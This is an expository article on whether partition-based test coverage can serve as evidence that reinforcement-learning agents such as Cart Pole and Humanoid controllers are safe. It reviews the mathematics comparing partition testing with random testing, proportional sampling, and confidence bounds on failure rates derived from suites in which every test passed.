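# Partition-based test coverage as evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent is safe

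## Partitions, coverage and the claim that an agent is safe

Partition-based test coverage measures how much of the range of situations a system could face has been tested. Testers divide that range into non-overlapping regions that together cover all of it (a partition, in the mathematical sense), run tests in the regions, and report the share of regions that at least one test has reached. Each region is called a cell, or in older papers a "subdomain" or "class". The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, and researchers have since applied it to reinforcement-learning agents, such as programs that steer a simulated car or keep a robot on its feet. If coverage is high and no test has failed, the result looks like evidence that the agent is safe.

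In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a reward, which is a number that is higher when things go well. Over many attempts, training makes the agent favour actions that lead to higher rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its parameters, so people run it and watch what it does.

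### A pole on a cart

Cart Pole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, illustrates most of the vocabulary. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start each test from four numbers, which together make up the test configuration: the cart's position, between −0.9 and 0.9; its velocity, between −0.3 and 0.3; the pole's angle, within 3 degrees of upright; and the pole's angular velocity, within 2 degrees per second either way. The testers change nothing after the agent's first push.

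The run that follows is called an episode. It fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, and succeeds if neither happens for 500 steps. A rule that decides whether an episode passed is called a test oracle. People choose the oracle's limits, and under this one an agent that would drop the pole at step 501 still passes.

Lin and colleagues took two precautions that not every tester takes. They ran all tests under one fixed random seed, so that a given start always produces the same verdict. When the environment or the policy involves chance, the same start can pass in one run and fail in the next, so a single verdict means less. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore records how often each test case fails over repeated runs. Lin and colleagues also checked that even the hardest starts in their ranges can be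 solved by some sequence of pushes, so a failure is due to the agent, not an impossible task.

### How fine a grid

Dividing each of the four starting ranges into three equal bins gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations of bins, called cells. Ten bins per range give 10,000 cells. In general, *k* bins in each of *d* dimensions give *k* to the power *d* cells.

Suppose a fixed suite has 500 tests, with starts drawn uniformly at random from the four ranges. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on generative models, gives the general formula for the expected number of cells such a suite reaches. It is the sum over all cells of 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the probability that one run lands in the cell and *n* is the number of runs. With *B* equally likely cells, the expected fraction of cells covered is 1 − (1 − 1/*B*)ⁿ. The table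 applies this to the Cart Pole starts.

| Bins per dimension | Cells | Expected coverage, 500 tests | Expected coverage, 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 625 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

The agent is the same in every row, and the tests are the same within each column. A tester can choose to report 99.8 percent and a critic 0.0005 percent, and both will have counted correctly.

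A tester could place one test in each cell instead of relying on chance to fill them. For Cart Pole with ten bins, that means 10,000 runs, which is manageable, but the approach becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Lin and colleagues also tested Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 motorised joints that has to walk for 1,000 steps without falling. Each test configuration is a small disturbance to the standing pose, consisting of 24 position values and 23 velocity values, each within ±0.01. With only two bins for each of these 47 values, the grid has 2⁴⁷ cells, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. (Lin and colleagues give the number as roughly 10¹¹, a slip that doesn't affect their point.) Their random testing took about 0.3 seconds per test. At that speed, running one test in each cell would take more than a million years.

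Published coverage figures also fall as the partition gets finer. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents CureFuzz, a fuzzer (a tool that makes new tests by slightly altering old ones). After 12 hours of testing a reinforcement-learning driver in a simulator, CureFuzz had covered 8.0 percent of the environment's states with five bins per dimension, 3.4 percent with ten, and about 0.01 percent with a hundred. The ranking of tools may also depend on the number of bins. Of two rival tools, MDPFuzz covered more than G-Model with five bins (7.3 versus 5.0 percent) but less with ten (1.3 versus 1.6 percent), although the margins of error with ten bins overlap slightly.

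In *SUN*, a study of how agents explore during training, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) looked for an intermediate bin size that would work for the Lunar Lander task and found none. The full state in this landing task has six continuous values and two yes-or-no values. Coarse bins put very different states into one cell. With 50 bins per continuous value, nearly every state the agent visited had a cell to itself, and coverage stayed close to zero for every method they compared. For this task, they measured distances between neighbouring states instead of using cells.

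The grid's outer limits affect coverage as much as the bins do. The official version of the task, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, starts all four values within ±0.05, a far narrower range for position and velocity than Lin and colleagues use. On the three-bin grid above, a suite of official starts, however large, can reach only the middle bins of position and velocity, which is 9 of the 81 cells, or 11 percent. If the grid were drawn around the official ranges instead, the same suite could score 100 percent.

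### What the cells divide

So far the cells have divided starting configurations. This is practical because testers set the start, so they can reach any cell, and each test falls in exactly one. But a passing episode takes the agent through 500 steps, and a grid of starting configurations doesn't record where the agent went during them.

Many researchers therefore divide the states the agent visits. Long before anyone tested neural networks on Cart Pole, Selfridge et al. (1985) divided the space of its four variables into 162 regions for a learning system to use. The cart and pole are always in exactly one region. The concern with safety is more recent. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed a coverage measure because random simulation may leave gaps in high-dimensional spaces, which could have fatal results once the agent is used in the real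 world.

Visited-state coverage is awkward as evidence, though, because it depends on the policy as well as the testing. A policy that balances well keeps the pole near upright and the cart near the centre, so it passes through few cells, while a clumsy policy passes through many. If both run from the same starts, the worse agent may well get the higher coverage. The coverage figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

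One can also partition pairs of a state and an action. Cart Pole has two actions, so 81 state cells become 162 pairs. This makes sense for an agent still in training, because it learns by trying actions. Yang and colleagues, for example, want the agent to take every action in every state of their grid-world tasks. A finished deterministic policy picks one action in each state, and the pairs it never picks stay empty however long testing continues. State coverage and pair coverage can also rank agents differently. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a study that trains agents to choose public policies in a simulated population, compared exploration over 750 training episodes. Neither of the two agents that covered the most state-action pairs was among those that covered the most states.

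Coverage can also be measured over whole trajectories, the sequences of states from start to finish. In a small grid world in *Finding Safe Zones of policies Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a set of 14 percent of the states contained more than 85 percent of a policy's trajectories from end to end. A tester who had examined only those states could report 14 percent coverage of states or more than 85 percent coverage of trajectories. The trajectory figure is closer to what a user of the agent will experience, but it doesn't show that 86 percent of the states went unexamined.

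*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys further variants for reinforcement learning. Some measures count how many equal sections of the state or action range the tests reach, while others check whether tests reach the edges of those ranges. One variant reduces the number of cells by considering only a few state dimensions at a time, such as every pair. With two bins for each of Humanoid's 47 starting values, there are 1,081 pairs and four cells per pair, which gives 4,324 cells instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Every test reaches a quarter of these cells, and twenty random tests should reach 99.7 percent. That figure supports a claim only about values taken two at a time, and the tests can still miss a failure that requires a particular combination of three or more values.

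Another limit of all these measures is that they count a cell as covered if it was visited at least once, so a cell with one visit counts the same as a cell with ten thousand. In the grid worlds of Yang and colleagues, every exploration method reached full coverage, yet the methods spread their visits very unevenly.

### Cells that nobody can reach

Coverage is the fraction of a partition's cells that the tests visit, and those cells can include situations that never happen. Gymnasium's documentation for Cart Pole lists positions from −4.8 to 4.8 and angles up to 24 degrees either way, but an episode ends at half those values. Three-quarters of a grid over the documented ranges of position and angle is therefore out of reach during a live episode, and a test suite that visited every position and angle possible in one would score about 25 percent. The documented velocities have no limits,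 so a tester who uses finitely many equal bins must choose where the grid stops.

Yang and colleagues point out that such documented limits are only advisory, and they used the narrower Cart Pole ranges for their own measurements. They had the same problem in other environments. Lunar Lander has no ceiling, so they cut the height off at 10. In Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Mountain Car (a car that must rock its way out of a valley), some combinations of position and velocity are physically impossible. They kept these combinations in the denominator because excluding them would have required knowing exactly which they were.

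Including situations that cannot arise in the coverage grid does little harm when two exploration methods are compared on the same grid, because both scores have the same wrong denominator and the comparison is still valid. It is a problem when coverage is used to support a safety claim. If a report gives 60 percent coverage, the missing 40 percent may be situations the testers overlooked, situations that cannot arise, or some of each, and these call for quite different reactions from whoever has to approve the agent.

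Some of the measures that Guo and colleagues describe set the limits of the space using the states the agent encountered in training. This removes much of the dead space, but it also excludes any state beyond those limits from the denominator. Unfamiliar states are surely among the first things a safety assessor would ask about.

Dividing starting configurations avoids most of this, because testers can put the cart wherever they want, including positions where failure is unavoidable. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* builds tests by replaying a recorded series of actions until the agent is close to danger, then giving the agent control and checking whether it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. It avoids starting from positions where disaster is already certain, since testers learn nothing about the agent's policy from a failure it could not have prevented.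 A cell made up entirely of such positions would add a guaranteed failure to the results, so testers have to decide whether to include it in the space.

### Two reasons to test

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, based their criticism of partition testing on the difference between two purposes of testing. One purpose is to find failures so that somebody can fix them, which calls for strange and difficult cases. Lin and colleagues, for example, direct their first Cart Pole tests towards the extremes of the starting ranges, where balancing ought to be hardest. The other purpose is to gain confidence that failures will be rare in use, and for that the tests have to resemble use.

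The standard definition of "resemble" here uses the operational distribution, which is how often each situation occurs when the system is doing its real job. The failure rate is the probability that an episode drawn from a given distribution fails, so it is undefined until that distribution is specified. If an episode starts in cell *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and a fraction θᵢ of the episodes that start there fail, the overall failure rate is the sum of *pᵢ*θᵢ over all cells.

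The failure rate in use can depend more on how often episodes start in each cell than on the agent itself. A policy might fail in 18 percent of episodes that start in one of the 81 Cart Pole cells and never in episodes from the others. If all cells are equally common in use, the policy fails about once in 450 episodes. If the bad cell supplies half of all starts, it fails about once in 11, and if that cell supplies one start in ten thousand, about once in 55,000. Coverage is the same in all three cases because it weights every cell equally.

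Estimating everyday performance and searching for rare failures can also require different test suites. Suppose that in real use 90 percent of starts fall in one central cell and the rest spread evenly over the other 80. A suite of 500 tests drawn from that distribution should reach only about 38 of the 81 cells, or 47 percent, whereas 500 evenly spread tests reached nearly all of them. The suite drawn from real use is the better sample of everyday performance despite its lower coverage, but the evenly spread suite searches the rarely used cells more thoroughly. If a failure in one of those cells would kill someone, there is a strong case for running the evenly spread suite as well. Hamlet and Taylor themselves thought partition testing was the only way to look for rare catastrophic failures.

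### From full coverage to safety

Coverage figures usually matter to outsiders when they appear in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts from a broad claim, breaks it into narrower ones, and attaches evidence to each. A coverage figure might support the narrower claim that testing was thorough. The temptation is to let it support the broad claim directly, by reasoning of this kind:

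1. The cells together contain every situation the agent can meet.
2. At least one test was in every cell.
3. No test failed.
4. Therefore the agent is safe.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. It would follow, for the kinds of failure the oracle can detect, if every cell were homogeneous, meaning that its tests either all pass or all fail. One passing test would then show that every test in the cell passes. Hamlet and Taylor observe that partition testing goes wrong because a cell is not homogeneous, so the tester's example succeeds but another situation from the same cell fails in the field. Each cell of the three-bin Cart Pole grid covers a third of each starting range, and there is no reason to expect a neural network to pass or fail uniformly across a cell that large.

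Hamlet and Taylor also reject the weaker conclusion that failures are probably rare, which someone might still draw without assuming homogeneity. They call it common wisdom that software will prove reliable once vigorous partition testing stops finding failures, but they hold that this belief is false unless testers run orders of magnitude more tests than they usually do.

Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole agent failed 226 of 100,000 random tests. If that is its failure rate over the starting ranges, and each of the 81 cells gets one random test, the agent has between an 81 and 84 percent chance of passing every test with 100 percent coverage. This holds whether its failures are concentrated in one cell or spread over all of them.

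## Mathematical comparisons of partition testing and random testing

If the testers of that Cart Pole agent had ignored the grid and drawn 81 starts at random from the whole space, they would have had a 16.7 percent chance of catching at least one failure. Testing one start in each cell of the grid would raise that chance to at most 18.3 percent. In the 1980s, researchers noticed similarly small differences between the two methods when testing ordinary software, and the mathematics they developed to explain them applies to any system whose tests fail with fixed probabilities.

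### The two detection formulas

In random testing, the tester draws *n* tests independently from one distribution. If the failure rate under that distribution is θ, each test passes with probability 1 − θ and all of them pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability of detecting at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

In partition testing, the tester decides in advance how many tests each cell gets. Write *nᵢ* for the number in cell *i* and θᵢ for that cell's own failure rate. If the tester draws at random within each cell, the probability of detecting at least one failure is

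1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^*nᵢ*,

where ∏ stands for the product over all cells. The sum from the previous section, θ = Σ *pᵢ*θᵢ, connects the two formulas (*pᵢ* is the probability of cell *i*). For a fair comparison, the *nᵢ* have to add up to *n*.

An example with two cells shows how much the results of partition testing and random testing can differ. Suppose one cell holds 99 percent of the inputs (the software counterpart of test configurations) and the other holds 1 percent. One test in each cell gives 100 percent coverage. If a tenth of the inputs in the large cell fail and none in the small cell do, the test in the small cell cannot find a failure, so partition testing detects one with probability 0.10. Two random tests will almost always both land in the large cell, and they detect a failure with probability 1 − (1 − 0.099)² ≈ 0.19.

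Now suppose that the large cell contains no failures and every test in the small cell would fail. Partition testing is certain to find a failure, while two random tests find one with probability 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. With the same partition and the same number of tests, partition testing is about half as likely as random testing to find a failure in the first case and about fifty times as likely in the second.

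### Simulated programs

Textbooks of the late 1970s disagreed about random testing. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), Myers described it as "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests. The disagreement prompted Duran and Ntafos to compare random testing with partition testing by simulation in *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984).

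Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 or 50 cells and put one test in each. Each cell had a 2 percent chance of having a failure rate above 98 percent. Otherwise, its failure rate was below 4.9 percent. The cells were therefore nearly homogeneous, which should favor partition testing, but its advantage was slight. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Since random testing doesn't require a partition, Duran and Ntafos suggested that it may often achieve more for the same effort.

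Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they repeated the comparison under many other settings. They began with equally likely cells, where partition testing does best if all failures are in one cell. With *K* cells, that cell has failure rate *K*θ. One test per cell then finds a failure with probability *K*θ, and *K* random tests find one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^*K*. The gap is widest when *K*θ is 1, which means that every input in that cell fails and no others do. Partition testing then always finds a failure, while random testing finds one with probability approaching 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as *K* grows.

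For the Cart Pole agent this would take about 442 equal cells, since its failure rate is about 1 in 442. With far fewer cells, the partition makes little difference even if all the failures are in one cell. For example, with 50 cells and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, random testing is 98 percent as effective as partition testing.

Hamlet and Taylor then varied the model of Duran and Ntafos. Changing the proportion of bad cells from 1 percent to 30 percent hardly mattered. Making the cells more homogeneous helped partition testing somewhat. When bad cells failed at least 80 percent of the time and other cells at most 20 percent, partition testing detected a failure with probability 0.96 and random testing with probability 0.95. When bad cells failed at least 99 percent of the time and other cells at most 1 percent, the probabilities were 0.49 and 0.34.

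They put random testing's relative effectiveness in that last case at 0.85, although 0.34 is only 69 percent of 0.49. They probably averaged the ratios of individual trials. If each of 25 cells again had a 2 percent chance of being bad, about 60 percent of the trials contained no bad cell, and in those trials the two methods perform almost alike, so the ratio is close to 1. Homogeneity may therefore matter more than it appears from their ratios. In a separate experiment, though, partition testing lost at most 22 percent of its effectiveness when they let the failure rates of bad cells range from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0.9 to 1.

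Partition testing benefited more from a high failure rate in cells that random tests seldom reach. When Hamlet and Taylor made failure-prone cells less likely to receive a random test, random testing's relative effectiveness fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.77. They also modelled "hidden" cells, which random tests hardly ever hit. Partition testing was certain to detect a failure if the hidden cells always failed, but its probability of detecting one dropped to 0.18 if they failed 1 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 it did only as well as random testing, and below that it did worse, because most of its tests went to cells that almost never failed.

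From this they concluded that a partition is useful when it directs extra tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which gives more tests to the parts of a program that somebody has reason to distrust, such as a routine with a history of failure or one written by the least experienced programmer.

### The best and worst cases

Simulation results depend on how the designers distribute the failures. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) instead uses algebra to determine which arrangements of failures favour each method. Partition testing works best when it groups the failing inputs together. If every input in a cell fails, one test in that cell is enough to detect a failure. Chen and colleagues point out that when every cell gets at least one test, the probability of detecting a failure is at least the highest failure rate of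 any cell. This bound does not hold for random testing, as the small cell in the example above showed.

Partition testing does worst when the failures are spread thinly through a large cell that gets few tests. Suppose again that 90 percent of Cart Pole starts in real use fall in one central cell, and that the agent's failure rate in real use is still 0.226 percent. If all its failures are in the central cell, about 0.25 percent of the starts there fail. One test in each of the 81 cells gives 100 percent coverage but only a 0.25 percent chance of detecting a failure, because 80 of the tests go to cells where the agent never fails. Drawing 81 tests at random from real use would give a 16.7 percent chance, about 67 times higher.

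Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure if all cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. A tester can check this condition without knowing where the failures are. The Cart Pole grid meets it when starts are uniform, so the grid's chance of detection cannot fall below the 16.7 percent of random testing. Under the same condition, the two methods are equally likely to detect a failure when the failures are divided equally among the cells.

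### Why proportional sampling is never worse

Few useful partitions have cells of equal size. T. Y. Chen and Y. T. Yu showed in the 1990s that partition testing is still at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure under proportional sampling, where each cell gets tests in proportion to its probability (*nᵢ* = *npᵢ*). The result follows in a few lines from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

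For each of the *n* partition tests, write down the probability that it passes. The list contains *nᵢ* copies of 1 − θᵢ for each cell. Its arithmetic mean is

Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*)(1 − θᵢ) = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − θᵢ) = 1 − θ.

Its geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of all the numbers in the list. For numbers that are not negative, the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Raising both means to the power *n* gives

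∏ (1 − θᵢ)^*nᵢ* ≤ (1 − θ)ⁿ.

The left side is the probability that partition testing misses every failure, and the right side is the same probability for random testing. So proportional sampling is at least as likely as random testing to detect a failure, and the two are equally likely only when every cell has the same failure rate (or when both methods are certain to detect one).

The proof holds wherever the failures are and for any partition, even a poorly chosen one. A tester could divide the Cart Pole starting states into equal slices by cart position alone, run one test in each slice, and still have the guarantee.

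Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation is safe for every program. Suppose a cell gets less than its share of tests, and failures occur only in that cell and are very rare there. Because failures are rare, the probability of detecting one is roughly the expected number of failing tests, which is *nᵢ*θᵢ for partition testing and *npᵢ*θᵢ for random testing. Since *nᵢ* is less than *npᵢ*, random testing is more likely to detect a failure.

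The benefit of proportional sampling also has an upper limit. The expected number of failing tests is Σ *nᵢ*θᵢ = *n*θ, exactly as in random testing, and the probability of seeing at least one failure cannot exceed either that number or 1. Comparing this limit with 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ shows that random testing always achieves more than 1 − 1/e of the detection probability of proportional sampling. The figure of 0.63 that Hamlet and Taylor found for equal cells therefore applies to unequal cells too, and exactly proportional sampling raises the probability by at most about 58 percent. In practice the gain may be much smaller. Chen and colleagues report a study of published programs with deliberately planted errors, in which the testers used as many equal cells as tests. The average improvement was about 7.5 percent and the largest was 27 percent.

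Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes partition testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing, the weaker one. In his simulations the two methods performed similarly, and going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised the probability of detection only from 93 to 99.95 percent. Chen and colleagues answered that probabilities near 1 cannot differ much, and that in a safety-critical system the step from 93 to 99.95 percent might mean life or death. They also denied calling proportional sampling the best allocation. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are and want to avoid a bad result.

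Testers who know something about the failure rates can depart from it. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) describes a "follow-the-crowd" rule that samples cells more heavily the higher their failure rates are. This rule too is never worse than random testing, and the tester needs to know only the order of the failure rates, not their values. A tester who gets the order wrong and samples most heavily where failures are rarest should expect to see fewer failures than with random testing.

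### Rounding to whole tests

The guarantee holds only if *npᵢ* is a whole number for every cell, and it usually isn't. In the example with cells of 99 and 1 percent, exact proportionality requires 100 tests. The table shows the results with fewer tests when the small cell always gets one.

| Tests (large cell + small cell) | A tenth of the large cell fails: partition | Same failures: random | The whole small cell fails: partition | Same failures: random |
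|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 9 + 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 49 + 1 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 99 + 1 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The guarantee does not hold in the first three rows, but by the third row the possible loss for these failures is only in the third decimal place, while the possible gain is still large. With two tests the loss is serious, and a suite with one test per cell may well be in the same position if its cells differ greatly in probability.

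Chen and colleagues describe a simple way to round a proportional allocation to whole numbers of tests. The tester first puts one test in every cell, then gives each further test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. If the tests can be divided exactly in proportion to cell size, this procedure does so. In a simulation of six rounding methods, with 40,000 allocations from each, about 99 percent of the allocations had a higher average probability of detection than random testing.

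The procedure cannot begin if there are more cells than tests, as with the two-bin grid for Humanoid, which has 10¹⁴ cells. The tester can merge cells until there are as many cells as tests, and the guarantee holds exactly if the merged cells are equally likely. Coverage is then 100 percent, but of a partition that the tester chose to fit the number of tests.

### Testing without an oracle for single runs

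*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, December 2025) extended proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, which testers use when they cannot tell whether a single output is correct but know how the outputs of several runs should be related. For a program that computes sines, one such relation is sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). Cart Pole's physics are the same in mirror image, so a tester might require an agent that pushes left from one start to push right from its mirror image. An agent could break this rule without ever dropping the pole, so the test would check consistency and not safety directly.

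Here, each pass or fail verdict applies to a group of related runs instead of a single run. Zhou and colleagues proved that proportional sampling is still never worse than random selection, whether testers use it to choose the initial inputs or the groups. Their proof starts with two cells and adds more by induction.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on eight programs with 184 mutants, which are copies with a small deliberate fault. For choosing initial inputs, the method did better than random selection on 47 percent of the mutants and worse on 6 percent. For choosing groups, it did better on 40 percent and worse on 11 percent. They attribute the losses to rounding, because the proof allows fractions of a test but real suites contain only whole tests.

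Rounding probably explains the largest gains too. For a program that checks whether two dates fall on the same day, the average probability of detection rose from 0.06 to 0.28 when they chose initial inputs this way. For one that computes income tax, it rose from 0.08 to 0.44 when they chose groups this way. Both are more than fourfold increases, whereas exactly proportional sampling cannot produce an increase of more than 58 percent. But the rounding procedure gives every cell at least one test, and the cells of the income-tax program vary widely in size. Its smallest cells presumably got far more than their share of tests and contained some of the faults. That would be the advantage Hamlet and Taylor identified, which depends on failures being in the cells that get the extra tests, and the proof does not guarantee that they will be.

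### When nobody knows the failure rates

The comparisons so far assume a given set of cell failure rates. Gutjahr (1999) argued in *Partition testing vs. random testing* that this assumption systematically favours random testing. A tester doesn't know the rates beforehand, so he treated them as random variables and compared the methods on average.

A simple version of his model has *k* cells with one test in each. The cells' failure rates are independent and have the same expected value μ, so the expected probability that all the partition tests pass is (1 − μ)^*k*. The probability that *k* random tests all pass is (1 − θ)^*k*, where θ is the overall failure rate, which is now uncertain but also has expected value μ. Because (1 − θ)^*k* is convex in θ, its average over the possible values of θ is at least (1 − μ)^*k*. On average, random testing is therefore at least as likely as partition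 testing to miss every failure.

The difference is greatest when one cell holds nearly all the inputs. Suppose there are ten cells, and each independently has a 1 percent chance that every input in it causes a failure. Ten random tests will almost all land in the largest cell, so they have only about a 1 percent chance of detecting a failure. One test per cell has a 9.6 percent chance. Gutjahr showed that with *k* cells, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to detect a failure. The worst case for partition testing is when the cells' failure rates are equal and known with certainty, and the two methods then tie.

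Gutjahr's result seems to contradict the Cart Pole example, in which partition testing did 67 times worse. That example placed every failure in the one cell with too few tests, whereas Gutjahr averages over uncertainty about which cells are bad. His result depends on a small cell being as likely to be bad as a large one, which is plausible if the cells correspond to separate features of a program, each with its own code. The cells of a grid over a neural network's starting states aren't separate in this way, because the same parameters choose the actions in every cell, and neighbouring cells are likely to fail together. Gutjahr also studied a model with dependent failure rates, and partition testing was consistently better there too, so dependence alone doesn't undo his result. But the tester still has to believe that Gutjahr's model of uncertainty fits the agent.

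In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), Nair, James and colleagues also defended partition testing and said that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect. They used the statistical theory of experimental design to generate partitions, and illustrated this on a real application. Experimental designs select a small subset of the possible combinations of settings. If each of the four Cart Pole values has three bins, for example, a standard design includes every pair of bins from any two values in nine runs, while testing every full combination takes 81.

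Chen and colleagues take from Nair and colleagues a useful way to express the effect of a partition. For any allocation, define

ρ = 1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^(*nᵢ*/*n*).

The probability of detection by partition testing is then 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ, as if the tester were randomly testing a system with failure rate ρ. In the two-cell example with one test in each cell, ρ is about 0.05 when a tenth of the large cell fails, although the true failure rate θ is 0.099. When the whole small cell fails, ρ is 1 and θ is 0.01. A suite with no failures puts an upper limit on ρ. Under proportional sampling, ρ is never smaller than θ, so the same limit applies to θ. Other allocations don't guarantee this.

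### The cost of choosing tests

In all these comparisons, both methods run the same number of tests. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, gave them the same amount of time instead. Choosing a test from a particular cell can require analyzing the program, so they assumed each systematic test takes *c* times as long as a random one.

The model favors systematic testing because it assumes that every cell is homogeneous, outcomes are deterministic, and the systematic tester never samples a cell twice. Confidence *x* means that a fraction *x* of all inputs lie in sampled cells. If the cells are equal in size, systematic testing needs *x* times as many tests as there are cells. Random testing needs about −ln(1 − *x*) times as many tests as there are cells, because its tests increasingly land in cells it has already sampled. If one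 systematic test takes *c* times as long as one random test, the two methods take equally long when *c* is about −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*, which is 2.0 for 80 percent confidence and 4.65 for 99 percent.

Suppose the inputs are divided into 100 equal cells, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 80 units, random testing has sampled cells holding 55 percent of the inputs, compared with 40 percent for systematic testing. Both reach 80 percent after about 160 units, and systematic testing is ahead from then on.

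For cells of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper bound of 1/(e*x* − e*x*²) on *c*, the time a systematic test takes divided by the time a random test takes, where *x* is the target confidence. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the target is 90 percent confidence, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds to keep its advantage. In their simulations, systematic tests generally had to be considerably faster than the bound. Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once random tests discover new cells too slowly.

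How much this matters for a reinforcement-learning agent depends on whether the cells divide the starting states or the states the agent reaches later. Drawing a Cart Pole start from one cell of the starting grid takes no longer than drawing one from the whole range, so *c* is practically 1 and the effort per test is no reason to prefer random testing. But to get the agent to visit a particular state in the middle of an episode, the tester may have to search through many runs for a start that leads there, and *c* could easily exceed 4.

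### Which assumptions hold for a learned policy

Fixed failure rates are a reasonable assumption once training has stopped. Further training changes the policy, and therefore every θᵢ, so a calculation for the old version no longer applies. The detection formulas still hold when the environment is random, provided the random influences are independent from one test to the next. θᵢ is then the probability that an episode from cell *i* fails, averaged over the starts and the chance events. Böhme and Paul's model fits a random environment less well, because it assumes that one test is enough to determine whether a whole cell fails.

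Tests are independent if the testers draw each start afresh and reset the simulator every time, but not if they use a fuzzer such as CureFuzz, whose new tests depend on its earlier ones. The formulas also assume that testers draw at random within each cell, from the same distribution as random testing but restricted to that cell. The proof of proportional sampling therefore does not cover a suite that tests the midpoint of each cell, though many people would find that choice natural. For a given policy under a fixed seed, the result at each midpoint is fixed, and testers cannot infer it from θᵢ.

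The probabilities *pᵢ* are easy to obtain in a simulator, where the testers choose the distribution of starts. Leung and colleagues note that only the relative sizes of the cells matter, and that testers can estimate these by sampling. The probabilities are much harder to find for real use because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a new product has no record of use, patterns of use change, and different users do different things. Chen and colleagues therefore work with a uniform distribution, which is acceptable for finding faults. But a guarantee relative to uniform random testing does not carry over to tests drawn from real use. If the proportions are uniform and real use is concentrated in a few cells, those cells may get too few tests.

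The formulas do not apply to visited-state coverage, because they require every test to belong to exactly one cell and an episode passes through many. Hamlet and Taylor discuss the same difficulty with statement coverage in ordinary software, where one input executes many statements. They restore a true partition by treating each overlap as a separate cell. For an agent, this would mean grouping episodes by the exact set of state cells they visit. With 81 state cells there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ such sets. An agent would produce only a tiny fraction of them, but the testers don't know in advance which ones, or how probable each is. They therefore cannot allocate tests in proportion to those probabilities, and a suite with high visited-state coverage could be less likely to detect a failure than the same number of random episodes.

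## What a test suite without failures shows about the failure rate

When every test in a suite passes, either the agent seldom fails or the tests happened to miss its failures. The formulas for detecting a failure help to tell these apart, because an agent that fails often is unlikely to pass a long run of tests. The upper limit they give on the failure rate depends on how many tests the testers ran and how they chose them, and much less on how many cells the tests reached.

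### From passes to an upper limit

Suppose testers draw *n* tests independently from the operational distribution and all of them pass. An agent with failure rate θ produces this result with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Now pick a small probability α, such as 0.05, and rule out every failure rate that would make the result less probable than α. The rates that remain satisfy

θ ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

For α = 0.05, the right-hand side is a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. When *n* is large, it is close to ln(1/α)/*n*, which is about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence and 4.6/*n* at 99 percent. So at 95 percent confidence, 300 passes support a failure rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 support one below 0.1 percent.

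Nuclear engineers have relied on this kind of calculation. The computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 emergencies, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). Littlewood and Wright (1997) calculate in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that 99 percent confidence in such a claim requires at least 4,603 passes.

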